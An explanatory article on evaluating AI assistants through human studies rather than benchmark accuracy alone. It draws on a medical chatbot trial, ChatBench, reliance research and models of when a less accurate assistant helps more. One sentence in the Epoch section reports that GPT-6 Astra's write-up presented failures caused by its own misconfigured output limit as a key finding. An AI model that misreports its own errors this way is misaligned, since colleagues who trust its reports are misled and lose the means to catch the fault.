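# Evaluating AI assistants by how well they help people: methods beyond benchmark accuracy and their limits

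## What it means for an assistant to help, and what a benchmark measures

An AI assistant is a program, today usually built on a large language model (LLM), that answers questions, drafts text, writes code or carries out longer tasks at a person's request. Developers mostly evaluate these systems with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that the model does by itself. A smaller group of researchers instead compares what people achieve with the assistant to what the people, or the model, achieve alone. They study collaborative assistants, AI systems that a person works with on a task while still doing some of the asking, checking, correcting or deciding. The two kinds of evaluation can give very different results, and a medical example shows why.

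### A headache described twice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read short accounts of an illness that addressed them as the patient. They then had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose one of five next steps, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a chat window.

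One account described a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The symptoms pointed to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Two participants sent GPT-4o nearly the same message. Both mentioned the terrible headache, the stiff neck and the sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this partly as a fault of the model, because a small change in wording changed its advice so much. They also note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

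The person affects the result before the first message, by deciding whether to consult an assistant and what to ask it for. The researchers set the task here, but someone at home with the same headache might ask only which painkiller to take. Several participants phrased their requests as closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left little room for a useful reply. Many also left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant whose account pointed to gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

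The person has to read and judge each reply. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. GPT-4o's replies mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but participants often left it out of their answers. One participant apparently held back a symptom deliberately to test the model's suggestions against it later, while another followed the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident". When Meta's Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. In every case, the participant made the final choice of what to do.

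### How a fixed benchmark works

Bean and colleagues also ran the test without human participants. They gave three models the full text of each account and the questions, and collected 60 responses from each model for each account. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right next step in 56.3%. Participants who worked with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better alone. The researchers leave open whether people would do better with them.

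The version without people is in effect a small fixed benchmark, a set of tasks with known answers on which a tester scores a model without a human user. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a much larger one, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a study in which people answered some of these questions with a chatbot's help, describes the usual procedure. The tester puts the entire question and its answer options into the prompt, sometimes after five solved examples, and often requires the model to reply with a single letter from A to D. A program compares the letter with the answer key, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. For programming tasks, automatic tests can replace the key.

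Benchmarks of this kind are popular because they are cheap, fast and repeatable. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) published results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the day after its release, on 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building web applications. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, which cost $75 in total and took a median of 5.4 minutes each. Kryukov and Petrov had already given the same tasks to 16 other models, so they could place the new one on a leaderboard immediately. A tester can repeat a run as often as needed because the model starts afresh each time, unlike a person who has already worked through the problem.

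Benchmarks are not always cheap to run. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a 2026 test of office work in which the cheapest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about four cents per task and Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31. At the higher rate, one pass through the 91 tasks costs roughly $2,800, not far from the total of about £2,900 that Bean and colleagues paid their participants at £2.25 each. The bigger difference between a benchmark and a human study like theirs is in time and labour. Seven doctors had to write and review the accounts, data collection took nearly eight weeks in 2024, and the paper appeared in 2026, when OpenAI had long since moved on to newer models. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, which proposes benchmarks for teams of a person and an AI system, adds that human studies are harder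 to reproduce and that many machine-learning teams have little experience designing them.

Benchmarks are convenient for the tester because they leave out the user. Chang and colleagues point out that real users phrase the same request differently, omit information from early messages and rely on context in later ones. In a benchmark version of the headache case, every prompt would contain the word "suddenly", so the difference between the two participants could not arise, and nobody would have to pick the serious diagnosis out of several suggestions. To compare benchmark scores with participants' results, Bean and colleagues tested their models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of participants using it got the corresponding account right. The benchmark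 measured whether a model could produce the right answer from a complete question, which matters for an assistant, but users rarely supply all the information such a question contains.

### Three baselines and two comparisons

Measuring help starts with deciding what counts as a better result. *Effectiveness* is how good the result is, for example whether the diagnosis is correct or the code passes its tests. *Efficiency* is how much time or effort the result took the person. An accountant who reconciles a set of books in one hour instead of two, with the same number of errors, has gained efficiency but not effectiveness. Gains in one can also reduce the other, as when a person saves time by not checking the assistant's output and ends up with more mistakes. A study that measures only one can miss a loss in the other.

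For effectiveness, three baselines do most of the work:

- **User-alone accuracy** is the share of tasks that people get right without the assistant.
- **AI-alone accuracy** is the share that the model gets right by itself, which is what a fixed benchmark reports.
- **User-AI accuracy** is the share that people get right when they work with the model.

Researchers draw two comparisons from them:

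gain over working alone = user-AI − user-alone

synergy = user-AI − the higher of user-alone and AI-alone

Suppose people alone get 40% of a set of tasks right, the model alone gets 80%, and people with the model get 65%. The gain over people working alone is 25 points, but the synergy is minus 15 points because people with the model score lower than the model alone.

An employer who wants to know whether to give staff an assistant needs the gain, because the staff will be doing the work either way. An employer who could also hand the whole task to the model needs the synergy. In the example, if accuracy were all that mattered, the model should do these tasks by itself, since each person who joins in costs 15 points on average. (A buyer choosing between two assistants needs something simpler, the user-AI accuracy with each.)

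The two measures can move in opposite directions as models improve. When the model is more accurate than the person, synergy equals the gain minus the model's lead over the person, so here it is 25 − 40 = −15 points. If a better model raises AI-alone accuracy to 95% and user-AI accuracy to 70%, the gain grows to 30 points but synergy falls to −25. People get more help than before, but their accuracy with the model is further below what the model achieves alone.

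Negative synergy also does not justify automation when the task cannot be done without the person. Only the patient feels the headache, so the patient has to describe it to the assistant. The 94.9% that the models reached alone depended on a full written account by doctors, which no patient has. In such cases, the shortfall is better read as a measure of how much information is lost between the person and the model.

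### Finding out what the assistant changed

A person cannot do the same task for the first time both with and without the assistant, so researchers estimate the gain by comparing different people or different tasks. If people choose whether to use the assistant, those who do may be more skilled, more hurried, or working on easier problems, and the comparison will mix these differences with the assistant's effect. A *randomised trial* addresses this selection effect by assigning the assistant to people or tasks at random, so that other differences average out.

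In the medical experiment, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbot groups or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. Members of the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Because they had this help, the control group is a poor user-alone baseline in the strict sense, but it is a realistic comparison, since a person with a worrying symptom and no chatbot will usually search the web. The chatbot and control groups did not differ detectably in choosing the next step, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute that difference to the tools, but the result may not hold for other models or for people who are actually ill.

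Trials are slow, so evaluators often use a *proxy measure*, something easy to record that stands in for what they want to know. Examples include the share of suggestions that a programmer accepts and user satisfaction. A benchmark score is also a proxy when someone uses it to predict how much an assistant will help. Proxies can mislead. In the medical trial, a survey alone would have suggested that GPT-4o helped, because participants who had used it were more willing afterwards than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. But they had chosen the right next step no more often than the control group and had named relevant conditions less often.

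### An index and a day's work

Benchmark scores can also be a weak guide to useful work when no user is present. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which loses some detail. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points below it on the software engineering version.

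Leading the index does not guarantee acceptable work either, as Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). In November 2026, Epoch tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two that led the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

An earlier round in October, with earlier models, shows how this grading works. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee, and one attempt per task. The score was the share of rubric criteria met, the same criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026)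 report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. If a colleague submitted work that scored 65%, Epoch would reject it or send it back for revision. With so few tasks and only one attempt at each, small differences between models may be due partly to luck.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from older ones rather than to match a human standard, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

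Epoch's grading is closer to real work than a multiple-choice exam, but it still measures the AI alone. The models in the October round worked without human help, so their scores do not show which of them would be more useful to a person at Epoch. That would depend on how long the person needs to find and fix the faults, compared with doing the task from scratch. Some faults are much easier to find than others. In that round, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crammed with information that it failed to communicate, which a colleague would notice at a glance. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and its write-up presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A colleague would have to check the experiment's settings to catch that, and would not do so if they trusted the write-up.

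## Why a more accurate assistant can be less useful

How much an assistant helps depends partly on how easily a person can tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it fails only on a recognisable kind of task, the person can do those tasks and leave the rest to the assistant, but if its failures are scattered, the person has to check everything or accept some mistakes. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, in which the more accurate assistant is sometimes less useful.

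### Accept or solve

In the model, the assistant gives an answer with a confidence c, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The person can accept the answer as it stands, or ignore it and solve the task alone. Solving costs λ in time and effort and produces a correct answer with probability a. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. The expected payoffs are:

accept: c − β(1 − c)

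solve: a − β(1 − a) − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when (1 + β)c − β ≥ (1 + β)a − β − λ. Cancelling −β and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

accept when c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Solving a problem takes effort, so it can be rational for a person to accept an answer that is slightly less likely to be right than their own. The threshold for accepting an answer is therefore below the person's own accuracy, and it rises towards that accuracy as mistakes become more serious.

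This invented example uses β = 1 and λ = 0.05. A skilled person is right 95% of the time, so the threshold is 0.95 − 0.025 = 0.925. Assistant A is right 90% of the time and equally confident on every task. Assistant B is right 85% of the time, but it is certain and correct on half the tasks and 70% confident on the others.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-alone accuracy | 90% | 85% |
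| Skilled person (a = 0.95) | solves everything: 0.85 | accepts half: 0.925 |
| Less skilled person (a = 0.6) | accepts everything: 0.80 | accepts everything: 0.70 |

The skilled person never accepts an answer from A, so A doesn't help them. With B they earn 1 on the half they accept and 0.85 on the half they solve, an average of 0.925. The less skilled person's threshold is 0.575, so they accept every answer from either assistant and do better with A. The two assistants are equally useful to someone who is right 82.5% of the time. Anyone more accurate than that is better off with B, including some people who are less accurate than either assistant.

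An assistant can also become more accurate without becoming more useful. Suppose a new version of B is right 90% of the time on its weaker half of the tasks, which raises its overall accuracy from 85% to 95%. Since 90% is still below the skilled person's threshold, they keep solving those tasks themselves and gain nothing from the improvement.

When a person accepts every answer an assistant gives, how well they do depends only on the assistant's accuracy, so ranking assistants by accuracy also ranks them by usefulness. Accuracy therefore predicts usefulness best when the assistant is far better than the person. As models get stronger, this will be true for more people, but only on tasks where the model has the information it needs, which it often lacked in the medical experiment.

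### The model on real data

Bansal and colleagues tested their idea with simulated users. They trained classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, on two artificial datasets and four real ones (two on credit risk, one on criminal reoffending and one on deaths in hospital). They trained one version of each classifier with a standard objective that favours accuracy and another to maximise the payoff of a user who follows the rule above. In the main setting, this user never makes a mistake but loses 0.5 for solving a task, and so earns 0.5 per task when working alone.

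Training the classifier for the team raised expected utility in 10 of 12 comparisons but usually lowered accuracy. However, expected utility depends on the probability the classifier assigned to the right answer. When the researchers added up the payoffs from the actual decisions, the team-trained version did worse in 9 of the 12, including all eight on real data.

On one of the credit datasets, the standard classifier was right 73% of the time and raised the user's actual payoff to 0.575, from the 0.5 that the user earns alone. Its expected utility was only 0.487, so by that measure it seemed to do harm. Training for the team then made the classifier unsure about every case, which left the user to solve them all and brought the payoff back to 0.5.

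The model proves that a less accurate assistant can be more useful, but these experiments are weak evidence that this happens often. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) wrongly cites the paper as showing that higher accuracy can reduce team performance because people struggle to predict complex models. The paper's simulated users simply trusted the classifier's stated confidence, so the experiments could not show this.

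### The same argument in minutes

A similar calculation applies to efficiency:

total time = asking + waiting + checking + (chance of failure × time to redo)

Suppose a task takes 10 minutes to redo by hand, asking an assistant takes 1 minute, and the reply is immediate. If the assistant succeeds 90% of the time but its answers take 6 minutes to check, the user needs 1 + 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 8 minutes on average. If it succeeds 80% of the time and its answers take 2 minutes to check, the user needs 1 + 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 minutes. The more accurate assistant is slower overall because it saves 1 minute of redoing but adds 4 minutes of checking.

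*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, uses nearly the same equation but leaves out the time for asking. It puts the average time for an expert to do a task at 404 minutes and the time to review a model's attempt at 109 minutes. GPT-4o produced its attempts 327 times faster than the experts, and GPT-5 was 90 times faster. After adding the time for review, and for a full redo whenever graders had not preferred the model's version to the expert's, the researchers calculated that GPT-5 made the work 1.12 times as fast, but GPT-4o slowed it to 0.87 times the expert's normal speed.

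These figures combine separate estimates because nobody timed experts working this way. Many rejected drafts would need only small repairs, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if repairs took no time, GPT-5 would make the work 3.56 times as fast. A model that never failed could hardly speed up the work any more, because an expert who still reviewed everything would spend 109 minutes on each task.

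The equation assumes that checking takes a fixed amount of time and finds every failure. In Lijo's own model, people find more errors the longer they check, and they check longer when they expect the assistant to be wrong more often. Someone with accurate expectations therefore checks a better assistant less. They finish sooner but let through the same share of errors, until the assistant is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Someone who overrates the assistant finishes even sooner and lets through more errors.

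Lijo tested this with a Claude model reviewing draft financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. When it had the true rate, no briefs went out with an error. The experiment had no human reviewers, but it shows how judging by speed could favour the worse way of working.

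### Appropriate reliance

Both calculations require the person to know which answers to trust. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*, which usually means following the assistant when it is correct and rejecting its output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In many experiments, researchers measure both by asking people for an answer before and after the advice and counting how often they switch.

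Measuring how often people follow an assistant's advice is not enough to tell how much it helps them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that is right on two thirds of cases and a person who follows it on two thirds. The final accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only the wrong answers, and 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

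An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how this can mislead an evaluator. The AI advice was correct in 75% of trials. With one interface, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With a richer interface, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. They caught fewer errors with the richer interface, but their total share of appropriate responses rose from about 62% to 67% because they accepted more advice, both correct and wrong, and most of it was correct. Accepting all of the advice would have raised that share to 75%.

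The usual definition also depends on information people did not have when they decided whether to accept an answer. The less skilled person in the constructed example is right to accept every answer from Assistant A, but by this definition they over-rely on the 10% that turn out wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes judging the person's strategy instead, so that following the AI is appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

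Under the usual definition, a team of a person and an AI that scores below the AI alone seems to rely on it too little. Yet Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that in several experiments, most of the team's losses came from accepting wrong advice. They instead take the cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. *Reliance loss* is what the ideal decision-maker would lose by having to follow the AI as often as the person did. *Discrimination loss* is the rest of the person's loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. The two losses may need different remedies, because telling people how accurate the AI is may correct how often they follow it without helping them spot its errors.

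### How well people judge an assistant

People often misjudge how reliable chatbots' answers are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations. The models' confidence was a much better guide to whether an answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. An assistant may therefore have the information users need to apply the accept-or-solve rule but not pass it on.

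People also have to guess what a model can do from the few things they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it is harder to predict. A user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may give it all their maths, and will then get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

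Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about whether a model that had answered one question correctly or incorrectly would get another one right. They trained a small language model to predict such judgements and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight chatbots. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for users who required 99%. The 99% result deserves little weight, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and all the models are now old.

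Relying on AI can also work well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people got 81.7% of quiz questions right with AI help and little more than a third right alone. Even picking the best available AI system for each question would have gotten only about three quarters right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

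The accept-or-solve model also assumes that the person is equally accurate on every task. In practice, an assistant's usefulness depends on which tasks it and the person are each good at. *Why not both?* (2023) found that people benefited mainly when they were unsure and the AI was confident. An assistant that is confident only about tasks its user finds easy can save effort, but it will correct few mistakes.

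### What people do when the assistant improves

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested the part of the model about effort. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, each of which participants could solve themselves or by accepting an AI suggestion. The group with ordinary pay accepted 73% of suggestions on images where the AI was stronger than people and 22% where people were stronger. This is roughly what the rule predicts, though 22% is high for images on which the AI was weaker.

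If effort causes some of this deference, paying for effort should reduce it. A second group earned a bonus for solving any image correctly without accepting the suggestion. Acceptance fell from 51% to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly too, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many participants chose to solve an image, then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. A third group could earn the bonus only where the AI had low confidence, and the group's accuracy rose to 65.3%. The gain was larger on the images where people were stronger, from 49.9% to 57.3%, but this group completed fewer images. The experiment supports the effort explanation, but it didn't test whether a less accurate assistant can be more useful, because everyone had the same AI system.

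A field experiment with recruiters comes closer to supporting that claim. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI system gives people less reason to stay attentive, so the team can do worse than with a weaker system. Bansal and colleagues' users never become less attentive. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and, according to Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, to judge the applicants' mathematical ability. Big Think reports that recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the lower-quality AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more narrowly that lower-quality AI benefited the more experienced recruiters. That version better fits the constructed example, in which only the skilled person preferred the weaker assistant.

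People can also weigh the assistant's answer against their own, rather than simply accepting it or solving the problem themselves. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent when much of it is evidence they already have. Agreement then makes them too sure, as when someone counts two friends' opinions separately although both read the same article. If the overlap is large enough, a more capable AI can lower the person's accuracy because it gives them more evidence to count twice.

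Kong and colleagues fitted their model to the data from ChatBench, whose participants used either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They found that participants gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, double counting does harm only if more than about 86% of the AI's evidence duplicates the person's, and the actual overlap was fairly small. Trusting the AI as much as it deserved would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama.

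## Benchmark questions answered by people with an assistant

Researchers can measure how much a person raises or lowers an assistant's accuracy by giving the same questions to the model alone, to people alone and to people with the model. Because the questions are the same, differences in difficulty cannot explain differences in the scores. A single study can then measure both the gain over people working alone and the synergy.

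*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* has only two of the baselines, ChatGPT alone and laypeople alone, which it compares at deciding whether someone needs medical care. Outside emergencies, only o4-mini and o4-mini-high did better than laypeople, and those two recognised only half of the cases in which the person could stay at home. The paper suggests that people who are unsure whether they face an emergency may consult ChatGPT and assess its advice critically, but comparing the two baselines cannot show how well people would do that.

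In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) ran a small, early version of the full design as part of HALIE, their framework for studying how people work with language models. From a pool of 30 MMLU questions, 342 crowd workers answered half of the questions they were given alone and half with one of four models from the GPT-3 era. On nutrition questions, the model that scored worst on its own tied for best as an assistant, although each topic had only six questions.

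### How ChatBench worked

Chang and colleagues ran a much larger version for ChatBench, with 396 MMLU questions. They chose questions on elementary, high school and college maths, conceptual physics and moral scenarios, and removed faulty ones. The main study had 650 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their planned analysis in advance.

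Each participant answered three questions and an attention check alone, then nine more questions with a chatbot. The study randomly assigned the subject, the questions and the chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and could not copy and paste the question text.

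The study also randomized when participants could use the chatbot. In the *answer-first* condition, participants answered each of the nine questions alone before they could use the chatbot. This lets researchers compare the same person's answers with and without help, but trying a question first may change how someone uses the chatbot. In the *direct-to-AI* condition, which is probably closer to normal use, participants had the chatbot from the start.

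ChatBench contains 7,336 conversations and about 144,000 answers, including those from two pilot studies. Most of the answers came from the models alone. Chang and colleagues drew their main results only from the preregistered study. They also used the conversations to train a simulated user.

### The format of the benchmark matters

A model's solo score depends on how it has to answer. Chang and colleagues tested the usual method, in which the model must reply with a single letter, and one they called *free text*. In free text, they gave the model the question and its options with no further instructions, let it answer in any form, and had GPT-4o extract the final answer. They collected 50 answers per question from each model with each method.

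The table below gives the percentage of correct answers, with the direct-to-AI condition in the last column. The letter-only prompts included five solved examples. People's solo scores differ between the two models because different participants were assigned to each.

| Model and subject | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
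| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
| Llama, high school maths | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Llama, college maths | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
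| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

Letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10, so letting the model write a normal reply removed about half of the benchmark's error. In elementary maths, people using GPT-4o got 92% right, although the model's letter-only score was lower than that of people working alone and would have suggested that it had little to offer them.

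Lee and colleagues used the letter-only method in HALIE, according to Chang and colleagues. This may be one reason why HALIE's participants usually did better with a model than the model did alone.

GPT-4o raised people's accuracy in maths and physics by 14 to 29 points, but they still scored 7 to 21 points below the model answering alone in free text, so the synergy was negative.

Llama's results were more mixed. In college maths and physics, people with Llama scored five points higher than people alone or Llama alone, whichever did better. These gains could easily be due to chance, and no such gain in either condition was statistically significant. On moral scenarios, where people were much better than Llama, they scored seven points lower with it than without it, which could also be due to chance.

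### A 25-point gap shrinks

Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's free-text score was about 25 points higher than Llama's. People using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama in the direct-to-AI condition, and 5 points higher in the answer-first condition.

In the direct-to-AI condition, people with GPT-4o scored about 10 points lower than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama scored about 6 points higher than Llama alone, so the gap between the two chatbots shrank. We should expect some shrinkage whenever people rely partly on their own knowledge. If they ignored the chatbot on a random half of the questions and copied its answer on the rest, a 25-point gap between chatbots would become 12.5 points.

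The free-text scores still ranked the two assistants correctly, since people with GPT-4o did better in all five subjects in the direct-to-AI condition. But they gave the wrong size for the difference, which matters to someone deciding whether the better model is worth its price. For example, Chang and colleagues say a small model that runs on the user's own device might be preferable if people do only slightly worse with it.

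Solo scores predicted people's accuracy on individual questions less well. The correlation between the model's free-text accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using the model was about 0.45, so the model's accuracy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in people's accuracy. Few people answered each question with each model, which makes the measured accuracies noisy and lowers the correlation. Chang and colleagues therefore simulated the correlation they would have found if people had been exactly as accurate as the model on every question. The simulated correlations were between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise explains only a small part of the mismatch.

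The model's solo accuracy was even worse at predicting how much people would improve on a question, with a correlation of about 0.26. Using both the model's and people's solo accuracy to predict their joint accuracy raised the correlation to 0.55 in the answer-first condition and 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition. An evaluator could therefore improve forecasts by also testing people without the assistant, but the forecasts would still be wrong for many questions.

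### What people changed

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations to find out why the scores differed. They counted a conversation as resembling the benchmark if the person's first real message closely restated the question, the chatbot answered it, and the person submitted that answer. Only 34% of conversations met all three conditions.

In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Whether this raises their overall accuracy depends on how accurate they already are. If these rates applied to everyone, someone who gets 60% right alone would improve to 0.9 × 60 + 0.54 × 40 = 75.6%. Someone who gets 90% right alone would fall to 86.4%, because they have many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The chatbot would lower the score of anyone who gets more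 than about 84% right alone. The actual rates must vary with the person, the question and the model, but the calculation shows how an assistant can make an expert less accurate even if people using it are much more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right one.

In a pilot, 63 of the 66 answers that people corrected on a second try matched what the chatbot had told them. This suggests that the chatbot was usually responsible, but some people might have corrected their answers without help, and those answers would also match if the chatbot was right.

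### Losing an answer the model knew

The most informative failures are on questions the model got right in all 50 free-text attempts. When a person using the model still got one of these questions wrong, either the model had not given them the right answer or they had rejected it.

Across more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. So in most of these failures, the person had no right answer from GPT-4o to accept. Llama gave the right answer in 23% of its 116 such conversations.

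The main reason was that people asked something different from the benchmark question. In 69% of the GPT-4o failures, the person's first message did not closely restate that question. People often asked a related but ambiguous question, for example by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem.

In one of the study's questions, a bag has 4 red and 6 blue marbles, and someone draws two without putting the first one back. The chance that both are the same colour is 7/15. If the user forgets to mention that the first marble stays out, the chatbot may assume that it goes back in and answer 13/25, which is not one of the options.

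These percentages cover only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so they don't measure GPT-4o's usual performance. In Chang and colleagues' full results, people using GPT-4o got most questions right in every subject except college maths, where they got about half right.

Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment lost about as much accuracy after the chatbot's reply as before it, because they often left relevant conditions it had mentioned out of their answers. This later loss may have been smaller in ChatBench because its questions were multiple-choice. A person could check whether the chatbot's answer matched one of four options, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide which of several suggested illnesses to write down.

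### When people rescued the model

Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that people answered correctly while using the model, even though its free-text accuracy on them was below 10% when it worked alone. In almost half of these conversations, the model had given the right answer, so the person's wording seems to have helped it. In around 10%, the model started with a wrong answer or no clear answer and reached the right one later.

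In the rest, the person chose the right option although the chatbot had not given it. People successfully overruled wrong answers from Llama more often than from GPT-4o. Llama made more mistakes, so people had more chances to correct it, which helps explain why they narrowed the gap between the two models.

Some of these rescues were probably luck. Someone who rejects a wrong answer and picks one of the other three options at random will be right a third of the time. Such guesses would succeed less often in a study with open-ended questions.

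HALIE also provides evidence that people can learn to get more out of a model. Over the course of a quiz, Lee and colleagues' participants phrased fewer prompts as questions and included the answer options more often. One user of Davinci, a GPT-3 model that continued the text it received, found it better to type "cancer is caused by..." than to ask what causes cancer. Users of today's chatbots no longer need this trick, but the change in behaviour shows that results from someone's first few questions may not hold after more practice.

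### Paid participants and assigned questions

ChatBench's participants had no personal reason to want the answers, so they may have given up sooner than real users would. Chang and colleagues partly tested this by running one pilot with the 10-cent bonus and one without. The bonus made conversations slightly longer and raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, but a small payment is very different from needing the answer for one's own work.

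Medical students, who have more reason to care about medical questions, do not always benefit from an assistant either. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a randomised pilot trial with simulated emergencies, teams that could use an LLM were neither faster nor more accurate than teams without one. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the LLM chose a wrong answer. Observers thought poor prompts and too much trust in the model had contributed, but the researchers did not measure how precise the prompts were. The trial was also so small that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

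The ban on copying and pasting probably made ChatBench's participants do worse with the chatbot. Chang and colleagues argue that real users usually have a question in their head rather than in a document. That is true of someone asking about a headache, but someone asking about a contract or an error message already has the text and can paste it. For these users, the free-text score may be a better guide than the score of participants who had to retype the question.

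Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, let people paste questions into a chatbot and found that they improved on the model. The study asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants had the manual and a chatbot that searched it for relevant passages before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The chatbot ran on one of three Llama 3 models, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. Participants most often began by pasting the question. If that failed, they split the question into parts, added context or gave the chatbot a passage they had found in the manual.

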